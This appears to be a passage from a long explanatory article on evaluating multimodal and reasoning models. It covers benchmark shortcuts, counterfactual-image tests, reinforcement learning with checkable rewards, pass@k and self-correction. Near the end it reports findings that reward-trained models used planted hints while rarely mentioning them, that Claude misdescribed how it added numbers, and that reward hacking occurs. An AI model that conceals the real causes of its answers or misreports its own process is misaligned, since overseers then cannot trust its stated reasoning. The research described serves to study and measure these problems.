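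However, high scores without images don't show that the models failed to detect that the images were missing. The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required them to select exactly one option, so a model had to guess even if it detected the problem.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model could score by guessing, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that can't accept images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. These came from the public training set of ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of this kind. On the benchmark's private test questions, the text-only model scored higher than every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of the X-rays.

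Nobody can read an X-ray without seeing it, so many of the answers must be guessable from the text of the questions. The comparison with radiologists is unfair in one respect, because the small model had trained on 100,000 examples of the benchmark's phrasing and wrong options, and the radiologists presumably hadn't seen them. But developers also train multimodal models on public datasets, and a high ReXVQA score after similar training would be very weak evidence that a model could read X-rays.

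In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects when told to guess, better in five and the same in two. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the instruction made no difference.

They infer that the model works in two ways, and that when it behaves as if there were an image, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. That may be right, but the instruction to guess also asked the model to write down its reasons, and they didn't test the effect of this separately. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess. Under either explanation, this method will miss some of them.

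### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to repair existing benchmarks. They give the models the questions without the images, delete every question that at least one model answers correctly, and then compare the models on the rest. When they compared GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% in MicroVQA.

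Many of these deletions are due to lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options is wrong three times in four, so three models guessing independently are all wrong with probability (3/4)³, or 42%. B-Clean would therefore delete 58% of MMMU-Pro even if no question contained any clues to its answer. For the other two benchmarks, which have five options, the figure is 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%.

The real models did better than chance, so suppose that all three can work out the same 30% of MMMU-Pro answers from the text and guess at random on the rest. Each model would then score 47.5% without images, close to the 45% to 50% they actually scored. B-Clean would delete the 30% that can be answered from the text and another 40% that at least one model guessed correctly, or about 70% of the questions in total. Under these rough assumptions, more than half of the deleted questions could not be answered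 from the text except by guessing.

B-Clean lowers the scores on the questions that remain, which deleting good questions at random would not do. A model that can't read a certain microscope image may pick option B whether it has the image or not. B-Clean then deletes the question if B is correct and keeps it if B is wrong. This removes the model's lucky guesses but keeps its unlucky ones, so the model can score below chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, where random guessing would score 20%. Its drop from 61.5% therefore makes it seem to get less from the images than it does.

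The researchers acknowledge some of this. They call the cleaned scores relative because the scores depend on which models took part, and they warn against comparing them with any other model's score. (Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, though the other two models swapped places on two of them.) They also don't claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid, and they didn't examine what happens inside the networks.

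Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a more careful method in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested the model on every part. If the model scores much higher than it did before training, the benchmark's text contains patterns that a model can learn.

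The text-only model gained 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions cover the size, number and position of objects in rooms, and 13.1 points on CV-Bench. The patterns are easy to find. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

On MMMU, the text-only model gained nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52% of the multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without images mostly by using knowledge they already have, not patterns in the test. Varying the answers can fix VSI-Bench, but it wouldn't help with a question whose answer is in a textbook.

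They also show that a higher benchmark score can be misleading. After a video model trained on 10,000 questions written from the VSI-Bench templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. The 20.4-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the model became much better at understanding space.

Brown's group removed the most predictable 54% of VSI-Bench and, as a control, separately removed 54% at random. B-Clean lacks such a control. The trained model's advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points after the targeted removal, but stayed at 12.4 after the random removal. On MMMU, targeted removal did no better than random removal, as we would expect if MMMU had few patterns to remove.

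### Answering when the evidence is missing

A question can also be unanswerable even when the model is given the image. For example, a photo of the front of a shop doesn't show what is parked behind the shop. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested 11 models on 300 questions about ordinary photos, half of which couldn't be answered from the photo. They had first removed questions whose wording revealed that the question was unanswerable.

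When simply asked to answer, eight open models abstained on an average of 11% of the unanswerable questions, and three commercial models on 16%. When the researchers instead asked whether the photo contained enough information to answer, the open models recognised 78% of the unanswerable questions and the commercial ones 95%.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the commercial models also rejected about a third of the questions that the photo did answer. Asking them to judge whether a question was answerable made them more likely to reject any question. Even so, their overall accuracy at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones rose from 57% to 82%, so they had a good deal of useful information that they didn't use when answering.

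He and Chen found signs of this information inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. They compared the model's internal activity on answerable and unanswerable questions while it was judging whether they could be answered, and found a direction in that activity that separated the two. When the model was about to answer directly, the same direction ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 90% of the time.

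This resembles the "can't answer" features in Claude, except that here the signal rarely stopped the model from answering. He and Chen suspect that post-training causes this, since it mostly rewards models for giving answers. When they trained the model to turn the signal into an explicit decision before it wrote anything, its accuracy at choosing between answering and abstaining rose from 57% to 86%. The improvement was only about 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks built by other researchers, so the model seems to have learned mainly what missing evidence looks like in one dataset.

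### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

No-image tests can't show whether a model reads an image correctly. Suppose a model answers "four" when someone asks how many legs the animal in a photo has. It may have counted the legs, or it may have recognised a dog and remembered that dogs have four. Both methods need the photo, and they give the same answer on ordinary photos. A researcher can tell them apart by editing the photo so that the dog has five legs.

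*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested whether five leading models of early 2025 could count the legs on animals that an image generator had given an extra one. The test used 91 pictures, of 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and the researchers checked each by hand to make sure the extra leg was clear. All five models scored 100% on a sample of unedited pictures. On the edited ones, they were right 2.1% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was never right. Of the wrong answers, 94% gave the animal's usual number of legs.

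The same thing happened with optical illusions. In a famous one, two circles look different in size but are the same. The researchers also drew versions in which the circles really were different. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73% of the original illusions and 27% of the altered ones, an average of 50%, which is no better than guessing. Testing only the originals might have suggested that the model could compare sizes well.

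Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image barely helped. Removing the background helped more, raising average accuracy from 17% to 38% across all the tasks, which also included logos, flags and game boards. With fewer clues to what the picture showed, the models were less likely to rely on memorized information. Missing visual information doesn't seem to explain the errors, because a probe could read the number of legs from the output of image encoders with 95% accuracy.

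Newer models do better but still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4, on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair showed something familiar in its normal form, and the other showed it with a part added or removed, such as a rabbit with four ears.

| | Normal pictures | Edited pictures |
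|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Of the models, the largest version of Gemma 4 scored highest on the edited pictures, at 64.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, but the models' average was only slightly lower, at 46.8%, when they had to produce a number themselves. The human figures are majority votes among 25 people who had a few seconds per picture, so they hide individual mistakes.

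The scores of 2% and 50%, about a year apart, don't show how much models improved, because the two tests used different pictures. Accuracy in the later test also varied widely around the average. The models were correct on 82% of the edited pictures of housing but only 20% of those of insects and other bugs. As in the earlier test, most of their wrong answers (77%) were the usual number. They were much more likely to give it when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

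Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the name of the subject in the question, for example asking about an "animal" instead of a "parrot". This made almost no difference, so the model gets the usual answer from recognising the animal in the picture, not from the wording of the question. The answer therefore depends on the image, but on the wrong part of it.

Three changes each improved accuracy on the edited pictures by about 4 points: blurring everything except the parts to count, warning the models that some pictures were altered, and turning on their thinking mode. The main results are for models with thinking turned off, so they may slightly understate what the same models can do. However, the researchers tested thinking mode on only four models, none of them a version of Gemini.

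This kind of error is predictable because few dogs in the training data have five legs. Answering from what is typical is harmless in everyday use, where five-legged dogs are also rare. But people often consult a picture because something in it might be unusual, as with a medical scan or a photo of a damaged machine.

### Failing to see and failing to infer

When a model gets a visual puzzle wrong, it may have misread the picture or reasoned badly from a correct reading. Puzzles that need almost no reasoning help to separate these two causes. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 such puzzles, based on textbooks and visual tests for children and designed to rely as little as possible on language and knowledge. In some, the model has to find which line leads from one object to another, or which of several similar shapes fits a gap.

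Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to children from one school, with 20 children in each of four age groups. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four puzzles, so the comparison with adults on the full set is more reliable. The results are from January 2026, before Gemini 4.

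Gemini's score varied a lot between types of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule in a sequence of patterns | 100% | 67.9% |
| Choosing how a 3D object looks from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% |
| Finding a way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% |
| Following lines that connect objects | 89.5% | 13.2% |

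In one puzzle, tangled lines led from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described the route of each line in words, such as "follow the line to the left", but switched to a different line at a crossing and sent two of the objects to the wrong bins. The steps were in a sensible order, and the mistake came from misreading the picture.

Chen and colleagues think the cause is that models lose detail when they translate shapes into words. This would explain why Gemini does better when a puzzle has a rule that is easy to state. But their evidence is the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what the network did. Their test also can't rule out that the detail was already missing from the image vectors.

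*MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in questions about sets of everyday photos. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74% on analogies and 79% on deductions, higher than the students who took a sample of the test (58% and 71%). On spatial questions, such as where objects are relative to one another, it scored 25% and the students scored 80%. Each question had five options, so Gemini was barely above the 20% expected from guessing. A general weakness in reasoning wouldn't produce this pattern, though these results are from 2025 models.

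Researchers separated seeing from inferring more directly in October 2026, using pictures of objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. Each object appeared from two opposite sides, and the task was to report how many blocks of each colour it contained. People got every count right for 93% of the objects, compared with 7% for the best of 16 models.

One of these, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, got only 3% right. When the researchers showed it the same blocks as separate flat tiles, it got 52% right, so counting colours was not the main difficulty. The information also reached the language model, which produces the answer, since a probe trained on the image vectors entering it could recover all the counts for 65% of the objects.

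The researchers then trained the model on 800 more examples, which raised its score to 69%, and asked it which colours were the most common in each object. It was right 35% of the time when it answered from the pictures, but 74% of the time when they gave it its own counts as text. For objects it had counted perfectly, the figures were 41% and 99%. The model could easily infer the answer from written counts, but it often failed to do so from a picture, even when it had counted correctly from that picture.

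Whether a model can see something in a picture is harder to determine than it sounds, because the model can report it when answering one question and fail to use it when answering the next. A model that counts correctly but then doesn't use its counts fails to meet the working definition of reasoning, even if it can do the counting and the inference separately.

### A faint spot on a gel

The most recent test, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), has 161 tasks based on scientific images, which models can enlarge, crop and measure with software. Each model attempts every task three times, and a task counts as solved only if all three answers are correct. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 tasks (64%), two more than GPT-6 Astra.

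The all-runs-correct score is strict, since a model with an 80% chance of solving a task in each run solves it three times in a row only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Astra solved 63% in all three runs and Kimi 45%. Kimi's answers therefore changed between right and wrong on about 30% of the tasks, and Astra's on about 12%. Artificial Analysis uses this score because scientists can't rely on a reading that changes between runs.

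It also reduces the effect of lucky guesses. Three independent guesses, each with a one-in-four chance of being right, are all correct only 1.6% of the time. But a model that makes the same lucky guess every time would still get the point, so the score doesn't replace a no-image test.

One task uses an image of a gel, a jelly-like slab that separates proteins by weight. Each protein leaves a spot, and its height can be compared with a scale of known weights at the side. The models had to find the spot labeled 22 and estimate its protein's weight in kilodaltons (kDa). The correct answer was 40–50 kDa. The image is only 412 by 409 pixels, and the spot is faint. The label is a little above the spot, with an arrow pointing down to it.

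GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it to four times its size and gave the right answer after looking at the enlargement. It took six turns and made no measurements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It enlarged the area around the spot, increased the contrast, measured the positions of the known weights and calculated the weight corresponding to each height in the image. This gave 48.7 kDa for the middle of the spot, 49.7 kDa for the tip of the arrow and 53.0 kDa for the printed number. It also gave the right answer, 40–50 kDa.

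Grok 4.7 did the most work, taking 27 turns and viewing the image 20 times, and answered 50–70 kDa. In its last marked-up image, it circled the number and the tip of the arrow, and it cited both in its answer. It seems to have measured the label instead of the spot. The two are only 13 pixels apart but fall on opposite sides of 50 kDa, so measuring the label more carefully could not have corrected the answer.

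Claude's calculation comes closest to reasoning that an outsider can check, because each number refers to a place in the image and a different height would have produced a different weight. Astra's answer was equally correct, but its short record contains nothing to check. It may have compared the spot with the scale at a glance, as an experienced biologist would. Moving the spot a few pixels up the gel while leaving the number where it is would be a good way to test this.

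## What written reasoning and reinforcement learning add

A transformer that answers immediately has to fit its whole calculation into one pass through its layers, and a longer question doesn't add layers. Writing out steps before the answer gives it more passes.

### A longer calculation and a place to store it

Given a list of 100 shuffles of five cups in a row, the easy way to find the final order is to write down the order after every shuffle, because each step then needs only the latest order and the next shuffle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that written steps can help transformers in the same way. A transformer's depth limits how many steps it can do in sequence, but writing *T* intermediate tokens raises that limit to *T*.

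The tokens also store results. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the last layer's result can reach the first layer of the next pass only as a written token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state". With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its memory tape.

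A transformer gains little from written steps if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but it gains a lot if their number grows in proportion to the length. For a list of 1,000 shuffles, that is roughly the difference between 10 written steps and 1,000.

These results show what a transformer with suitable parameters could do, and training might never find those parameters. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, instead asked what a model that has already been through training can do without its written reasoning. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any procedure with a fixed number of passes can reach. If someone replaces the written reasoning with filler, or with a copy of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling. In a version of the cup puzzle with 60 possible orders, the ceiling for long lists is 1 in 60,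 the same as guessing. (Part of this rests on a widely believed conjecture about what shallow circuits can compute.)

Small four-layer transformers matched the theory's predictions. They solved lists of 8 to 128 shuffles when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. He and colleagues also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points.

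This is strong evidence that the text affects the answer, but weaker evidence that every sentence does. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, while shuffling the tokens did as much harm as erasing them. By the end of its reasoning, a model has often written the answer somewhere in the text, and it can find that answer whatever order the sentences are in. Erasing the text therefore removes the answer as well as the steps that led to it.

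### Rewarding answers instead of matching text

Pretraining teaches a model to write steps that look like the worked solutions in its data. In reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, the model writes several step-by-step solutions to each question, a program grades the final answers, and training makes the solutions that pass more likely and the others less likely.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, set out the two objectives side by side. Matching text means maximising

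Σ log π(*y* | *x*)

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to a solution *y* that someone has supplied for question *x*. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward,

*J* = Σ E[*R*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from π(· | *x*)

Here the model writes *y* itself, and *R* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Both sums run over the questions in the training data.

Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 6, and the supplied solution adds 60 and 42. The model could also get 102 by subtracting 18 from 120. Training it to match the supplied text makes the supplied solution more likely and this one less likely, while a reward based only on the final answer is the same for both. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out would also get that reward.

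GRPO, a widely used version of this method, compares each solution with the other attempts in its group. A solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training uses this one number to adjust the probability of every token in the solution.

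*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives when rewarding correct answers also favours sound reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to produce a correct answer, sound solutions have a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. For example, if sound reasoning gives a correct answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30%, with equal numbers of each, the average advantages are about +0.61 and −0.61. However, an unsound solution that reaches the right answer still gets +0.82, the same as a sound solution that does.

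How strongly training favours sound reasoning therefore depends on the gap between α and β, which shrinks when the questions are easy to guess. Many of the visual benchmark questions described earlier could be answered from the wording alone. If a model trains on questions like these, a solution that ignores the picture can earn nearly as much reward as one that uses it.

Developers can also reward the reasoning steps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested this on artificial problems for which a program could check every step. Rewarding the steps made the models' reasoning more accurate and reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. This is much harder when the problem comes from a photo or a legal case and no program can determine what the steps should be.

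### Thinking and Deep Think

In Gemini's thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it responds, and reinforcement learning has shaped that reasoning. Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 123,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon can reason for up to a million tokens because Google's programming interface can pause a long response and resume it later.

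In 2025, Google said that Deep Think uses "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several lines of thought at once and can compare, revise or combine them before it responds. Google has described the method only in general terms.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, eight attempts include at least one right answer 83% of the time. Deep Think can benefit from this only if it can select the right attempt. When wrong attempts give different answers, picking the most common answer may be enough. But if every attempt starts from the same misreading of a chart, they may all give the same wrong answer.

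### New ability or better odds?

The same arithmetic is behind the main dispute about reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. The model may therefore be able to solve a problem that it nearly always gets wrong. The average of this chance over a set of problems, called pass@k for *k* attempts, estimates what share of them the model can solve.

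*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on maths, programming and questions about images. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the models did better after reinforcement learning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

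A made-up example with two problems shows how a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% |
| One attempt, after training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% |
| 256 attempts, before training | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| 256 attempts, after training | 100% | 3% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation, solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts tested.

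A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts at each. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. On a set of maths problems easier than AIME, 24 of the 25 hard questions that the original model solved had at least one properly reasoned solution. Seven of the eight image questions did too, both before and after training.

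Wen and colleagues did the check on a larger scale by having another model grade the reasoning. When a solution counted only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The grader, a small reasoning model, may have favoured solutions written in a style like its own, although the researchers confirmed its reliability with manual checks. Yue's hand-checked sample was more trustworthy but very small.

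Another reply is that Yue's group tested models that hadn't been trained for long enough. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and found gains even on problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

Zhang and colleagues offer the clearest explanation for the conflicting results. They pretrained small models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew what the models had learned from. Reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were just within the models' reach, raised pass@128 on harder problems. Most standard maths questions resemble the first group because pretraining data include a lot of maths.

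The problems have to be within reach because the model learns nothing from a question if all eight attempts fail. The attempts then all have the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by giving models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each round of training. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new ability must have come from the worked solutions, which fits Yue's result on distillation.

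#### How small improvements can look like new abilities

A model might also solve problems it previously couldn't by becoming more reliable at each step. If it gets a step right 30% of the time, it completes five steps in a row 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it completes them 17% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models only on single operations in invented algebras, then giving them problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the original models failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of 60%.

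A model that fails 128 times may still have had a small chance of succeeding. With a 0.24% chance per attempt, it would fail all 128 about 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, while Yue could call it a better chance of producing a solution that was always possible, so they disagree mostly about the name. For someone who asks a question once, raising the chance of success from 0.24% to 17% makes a big difference.

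Other experiments show that mastering the steps isn't always enough. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that models that reliably performed every step could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. Reinforcement learning worked after a little practice with complete solutions. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two maths skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same failure and finds that training on combined problems improves the separate skills. The steps in Wang's problems may have been easier to combine because each problem repeats the same kind of operation.

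Models that learn to combine skills can go beyond their training examples. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. The working definition of reasoning requires this kind of generalization.

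There is less evidence that models invent new methods. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model to solve arithmetic problems either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. At first it chose between them at random. With reinforcement learning, it learned which method suited each problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95% on problems longer than those it had trained on. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% and never discovered the other. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most cases.

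Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than Google can afford. They show that reinforcement learning can make a model's existing methods more reliable and help the model combine them, but they can't rule out that it has added more to Gemini.

### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If a model switched to C when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

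Rewarding correct answers made a model's reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Researchers then rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to use the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so the training did not favour mentioning the hint.

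Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. A model that repeatedly answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, probably isn't getting its answers from the arguments. By their strict criterion, this happened in 0.14% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These low figures are compatible with Chen's, because most unfaithful reasoning doesn't produce a contradiction that a researcher can spot. Gemini is also hard for outsiders to study this way because Google generally shows users a summary of its thoughts instead of the original text.

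The text-only model that beat radiologists had no access to the X-rays, so its explanations can't have described what it found in them. Even when a model does receive a picture, it may base later steps on what it has already written, so one early misreading can lead to a long, orderly argument about something that isn't in the picture.

#### Why a false explanation can come with real reasoning

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the one. The researchers had found that the network used two pathways instead, so Claude's explanation was false, even though the network had calculated the answer.

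The hint experiments have a similar limitation. A model can take up a hint in a single pass, without writing anything, so the text may not mention it. A single pass isn't enough to track a long list of cup shuffles, so the information has to go through the written tokens, though not necessarily in readable English. The theorems by He and colleagues apply even if the text is unfaithful or makes no sense to a person, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) also notes that a trace can misreport its causes and still provide extra steps and storage.

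So researchers can't tell whether a model reasoned just from how convincing or accurate its explanation is. They learn more by editing a step and checking whether the answer changes, as in the sales chart example.

### Correcting mistakes without help

A model that checks its work should be able to improve an answer by reviewing it. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to look for mistakes in their answers and try again, without telling them whether the answers were right. On a set of primary-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two.

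Reviewing is a hard way to improve when most answers are already right. If a model has accuracy *a*, spoils correct answers at rate *u* and repairs wrong ones at rate *v*, its accuracy after a review is

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*v*

Self-correction improves accuracy only if *v*/*u* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *v* is the rate at which it repairs wrong answers, and *u* is the rate at which it spoils correct ones. GPT-4, with an initial accuracy of 95.5%, would have to repair wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones. Telling the model to find problems makes this harder, because the instruction suggests that the answer contains some.

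Reinforcement learning can teach a model to review its work better. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with rewards based on correct answers. Before and after the training, they gave it two attempts at each maths problem, with no feedback between them. Before, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Afterwards, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%.

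Both studies used models that are now old, and both used maths, where a model can find a mistake by redoing the calculation. A model can't check someone's birthday this way, because repeating the question gives it no new evidence. If it doesn't have the answer, the best it can do is abstain.

### Knowing more and abstaining more

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else teaches a model not to abstain because, like most benchmarks, it scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. If a model guesses a birthday correctly in two of eight attempts, an attempt that ends with "I don't know" gets the same advantage of −0.58 as one that gives a false date. A developer who wants the model to abstain has to reward it for doing so, for example by penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions.

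Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that measures both knowledge and abstention. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. The test defines

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer fully correctly, so it isn't the share of a model's answers that are false. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 60%, although it makes no more errors. The test's overall score avoids this by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones.

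The first results clearly showed that one model can answer more questions correctly than another and still abstain less often when it lacks the answer. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right with a rate of 26%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero overall, which is the score a program would get by abstaining on every question.

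Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, has since measured several versions of Gemini. The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly:

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Earlier | 53% | 88% | about 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Earlier | 55% | 50% | about 23% |
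| Gemini 4 Argon | Earlier | 50% | 15% | about 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | about 5% |

Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% when the test changed, so results from the two versions aren't comparable. On the earlier version, Argon got slightly fewer questions right than Gemini 3 Pro but gave about a fifth as many wrong answers. The drop in wrong answers came almost entirely from Argon abstaining more often.

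Random abstention couldn't have produced this result. If Gemini 3 Pro had skipped 40% of the questions at random, its share of correct answers would have dropped from 53% to 32%. Argon abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, so it must have some signal of which questions it can answer correctly, and that signal must affect what it writes. This is better evidence of a working check than truth directions are. The check is still narrow, because the questions are short, the instructions tell the model to abstain when unsure, and the test has no images. We also can't tell from the scores which part of Google's training produced the change.

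Carbon's higher hallucination rate comes from both effects. In every 1,000 questions, it gets about 100 more right than Argon and about 25 more wrong. The test takes off one point for each error, which puts Carbon ahead by 54 to 46. The two would tie at a penalty of about four points, and at nine points Argon would lead by roughly 29 to 16. Carbon is therefore the better choice for someone who checks every answer anyway, and Argon for someone who can't check them and for whom an error would be very serious.

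## Whether models solve problems they have not seen

Suppose a test includes this question: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 40. How many rolls are left?" A model that has memorised the answer and a model that works it out will both answer 32. To tell them apart, a researcher can change the numbers or add a detail that doesn't matter, such as nine of the rolls having poppy seeds.

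| Version | Correct answer | Model that recalls the old answer | Model that multiplies, then subtracts every other number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trays of 12, 40 sold | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 trays of 13, 45 sold | 59 | 32 | 59 |
| The same, nine with poppy seeds | 59 | 32 | 50 |

The model in the last column has learned a template for this type of question. It still answers correctly when the numbers change, but fails when the question includes a number it should ignore. Adding the poppy seeds to a text problem is roughly like adding a fifth leg to a photo of a dog, because both alter a familiar pattern.

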